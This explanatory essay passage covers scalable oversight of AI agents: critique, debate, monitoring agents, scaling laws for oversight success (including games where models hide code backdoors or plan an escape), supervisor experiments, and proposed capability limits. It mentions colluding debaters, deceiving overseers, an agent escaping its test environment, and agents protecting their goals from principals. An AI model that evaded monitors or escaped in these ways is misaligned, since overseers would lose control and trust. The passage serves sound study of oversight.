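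The translator could do the same with a single page stating, for example, that she keeps the first half of June free, that no client provides more than a third of her income, and that she translates one novel a year. She can understand and rewrite that page however capable her agent becomes. RISE, the Swedish research institute, takes a similar view of managing many agents at once. Control in that case cannot mean access to every detail, but it does require signals good enough to act on. Both approaches need something to reliably check the agent's acts against the page and send the signals. If the agent is beyond her understanding, that will probably have to be another AI system.

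### Using one AI system to check another

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control, which prevents failures, from oversight, which detects and remedies them. By this distinction, AI-assisted oversight counts as control only if it works before the harm is done. Researchers usually use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills.

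Suppose the translator's agent recommends signing the contract with the unlimited penalty clause. In critique, a second model looks for faults in the contract and the recommendation, and reports that the penalty has no upper limit. The translator can then read the clause and confirm that the criticism is correct, which is much easier than finding the fault herself. Critique fails if the second model misses the clause, or if it lists 40 faults and she stops reading after ten.

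In debate, one model argues for signing and another against. They answer each other's arguments over several rounds, and then the translator decides. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, so neither model can deceive her when an equally able opponent can respond. This could fail if the models colluded, or if the wrong side were easier to argue persuasively.

A second agent can also watch the first and interrupt it before it signs. This takes none of the translator's attention until the second agent finds a problem, but she depends on its judgement of what counts as one.

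Developers can also build such checks into training. In recursive reward modelling, they train a hierarchy of evaluators that ultimately rests on human judgement. Process reward models score each step of a model's reasoning, not only its answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it too early to rank these methods for working agents. The evidence for debate is mainly theoretical, and the evidence for scoring steps comes mostly from mathematics and programming, where a step is often clearly right or wrong, unlike most steps in a negotiation.

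All of these methods raise the problem of who checks the checker. A checker weaker than the agent may miss its mistakes or be deceived by it. A checker as strong as the agent needs checking itself, and a third system used to check it would need checking too.

An AI system that wanted help from a stronger one would face the same problem. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) uses economic theory to analyse a superintelligence that wants to make paperclips and could switch on another AI specialised in accumulating power. If humans cannot control such systems, the paperclip maker cannot control the second AI either, so it refrains from switching it on. This might limit how far AI systems hand power to stronger successors. It is less reassuring for people, because an agent that protects its goals from a successor may protect them from its principal too.

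The regress of systems checking other systems can end in a check that needs no judgement, such as a bank limit or a program that verifies proofs. Otherwise it has to end in a system that people have good reason to trust. In one proposal, people build that trust in stages by verifying a modest system, using it to verify a slightly stronger one, and so on. Whether this works depends on how often each stage fails.

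### How the odds change with the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this by treating oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent that tries to defeat it. They rated language models in each role with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer's score in the game is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the overseer wins with probability

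1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*) ÷ 400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven. The researchers then related skill in each game to general ability, measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They expected a model below some minimum ability to gain no skill from small improvements, and a model that has mastered a game to gain no more. They confirmed this with a counting game that has a known winning strategy.

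Researchers applied the method to four games that resemble oversight and estimated how often it would succeed, with the best number of stages, against a system 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among a group of players through discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after reading an argument between two models | 51.7% |
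| Backdoor Code | Find a fault that the opponent has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate has the best result in the table, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In debate and the wargame, overseers improved with more capable models while opponents hardly did, which is encouraging. In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more from general ability than overseers did, mostly because stronger models more often produced working backdoors, not because their backdoors were harder to spot.

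The benefit of working in stages can be calculated for a simple case. Suppose an overseer beats an opponent of equal general ability ten times in eleven, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a player's score in either role. Against a system 800 points ahead, a single overseer wins 9% of the time. With four stages of 200 points, each stage succeeds 76% of the time, and all four have to:

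0.76⁴ ≈ 33%.

Stages therefore help a good deal, but the same overseer could win 58% of the time with two stages if the gap were 400 points. At 800 points, a fifth stage would slightly lower the overall chance of winning, because it adds another step that can fail. If the overseer had no advantage over an equal opponent, a single stage would be best, and the overseer would win only 9% of the time even at 400 points.

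Failures also accumulate if people repeat the process for each new generation of AI. Engels and colleagues give the chance of keeping control until time *t* as

(1 − *p*)^(*t* ÷ *τ*),

where *p* is the chance of failure each time and *τ* is the interval between attempts. With a 10% chance of failure and a new generation every six months, control would have a half-life of about three years and three months. At 1%, it would be about 34 years. Much therefore depends on *p*, and estimates of it by prominent AI researchers range from negligible to more likely than not.

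These percentages are rough. Engels and colleagues used models from around the time of GPT-4o, told them to act deceptively, and simulated only single stages. In the wargame, a third model decided whether the AI had escaped, and writing an escape plan is much easier than carrying one out. The general decline in oversight success as the capability gap grew is more reliable than the exact percentages.

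In a newer experiment, *ReplayRCA* (2026), supervising models watched worker agents over 87 runs and decided when to interrupt them. The best supervisor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, prevented 29.1 points of damage after subtracting points for its interruptions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, did about as well with 27.5. Careful supervision seemed to matter more than model size, because these two reasoned longest before each decision.

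The supervisors raised false alarms on 16 of the 90 occasions (18%) when they watched the strongest worker, a Qwen model, do a job successfully, and on five of 59 (8%) when they watched weaker workers do so. Perhaps a better agent's correct but unusual steps look like mistakes to a supervisor, though a difference this size could also be due to chance. All the failed runs came from the weaker workers, so the experiment did not test whether the supervisors would catch the strongest worker's failures. Those failures matter most to the translator, since she would be least likely to notice them herself.

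*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) seeks formal guarantees by making agents more cautious rather than making their judges more capable. It adapts methods for conservative behaviour that researchers first developed for toy problems, and adds a statistical calibration to provide the guarantees while the agent is in use. Companies have been slow to adopt research of this kind. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol such as debate in production. It also found no literature on how human oversight could keep up with large volumes of AI output.

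### Holding down the gap

In October 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but did not remove anything.

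Anthropic's own case begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, though the company acknowledges that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. That claim becomes harder to support as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

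If limited capability keeps the risk low, one response is to limit capability. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they also warn that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This warning from a company trying to build superintelligence is close to Aguirre's argument from speed and depth.

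A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's leaders favour perplexity, which its chief scientist had proposed a week earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, regards progress in predicting text as the key to understanding advances in AI. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity on that text is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

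A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a lower figure means better prediction. But perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text, so it may miss abilities that come from later training or from the tools an agent can use. A limit on perplexity might also lead companies to improve their agents through later training and tools instead.

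It is hard to compare AI systems' capabilities with people's ability to contain them, because neither has an agreed measure. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a gap between what AI systems can do and what developers, governments and technical safeguards can contain. They point out that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, because safeguards may be stronger than they need to be, while a gap that stays the same may already be unsafe. A cap on perplexity would therefore help only if somebody also showed that people can contain systems at that level. OpenAI's leaders partly accept this, since they want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

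Aguirre's argument from circumstances is the hardest one for such proposals to answer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the essay "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That may be too harsh, because companies have sometimes slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its test environment, which it says had "a real competitive cost".

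Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Neither step binds Anthropic's rivals, and OpenAI's leaders want shared rules so that cautious companies are not left behind.

A shared limit could preserve some of what makes it safe for the translator to rely on a lawyer. If AI systems could not far exceed the best human experts, those experts could still check her agent's contracts, even though the agent was far better at contracts than she was. But a limit on a model's intelligence does not limit how fast it runs or how many copies work at once, so an agent no smarter than the best human negotiator could still conclude 400 negotiations while she was reading about the first.
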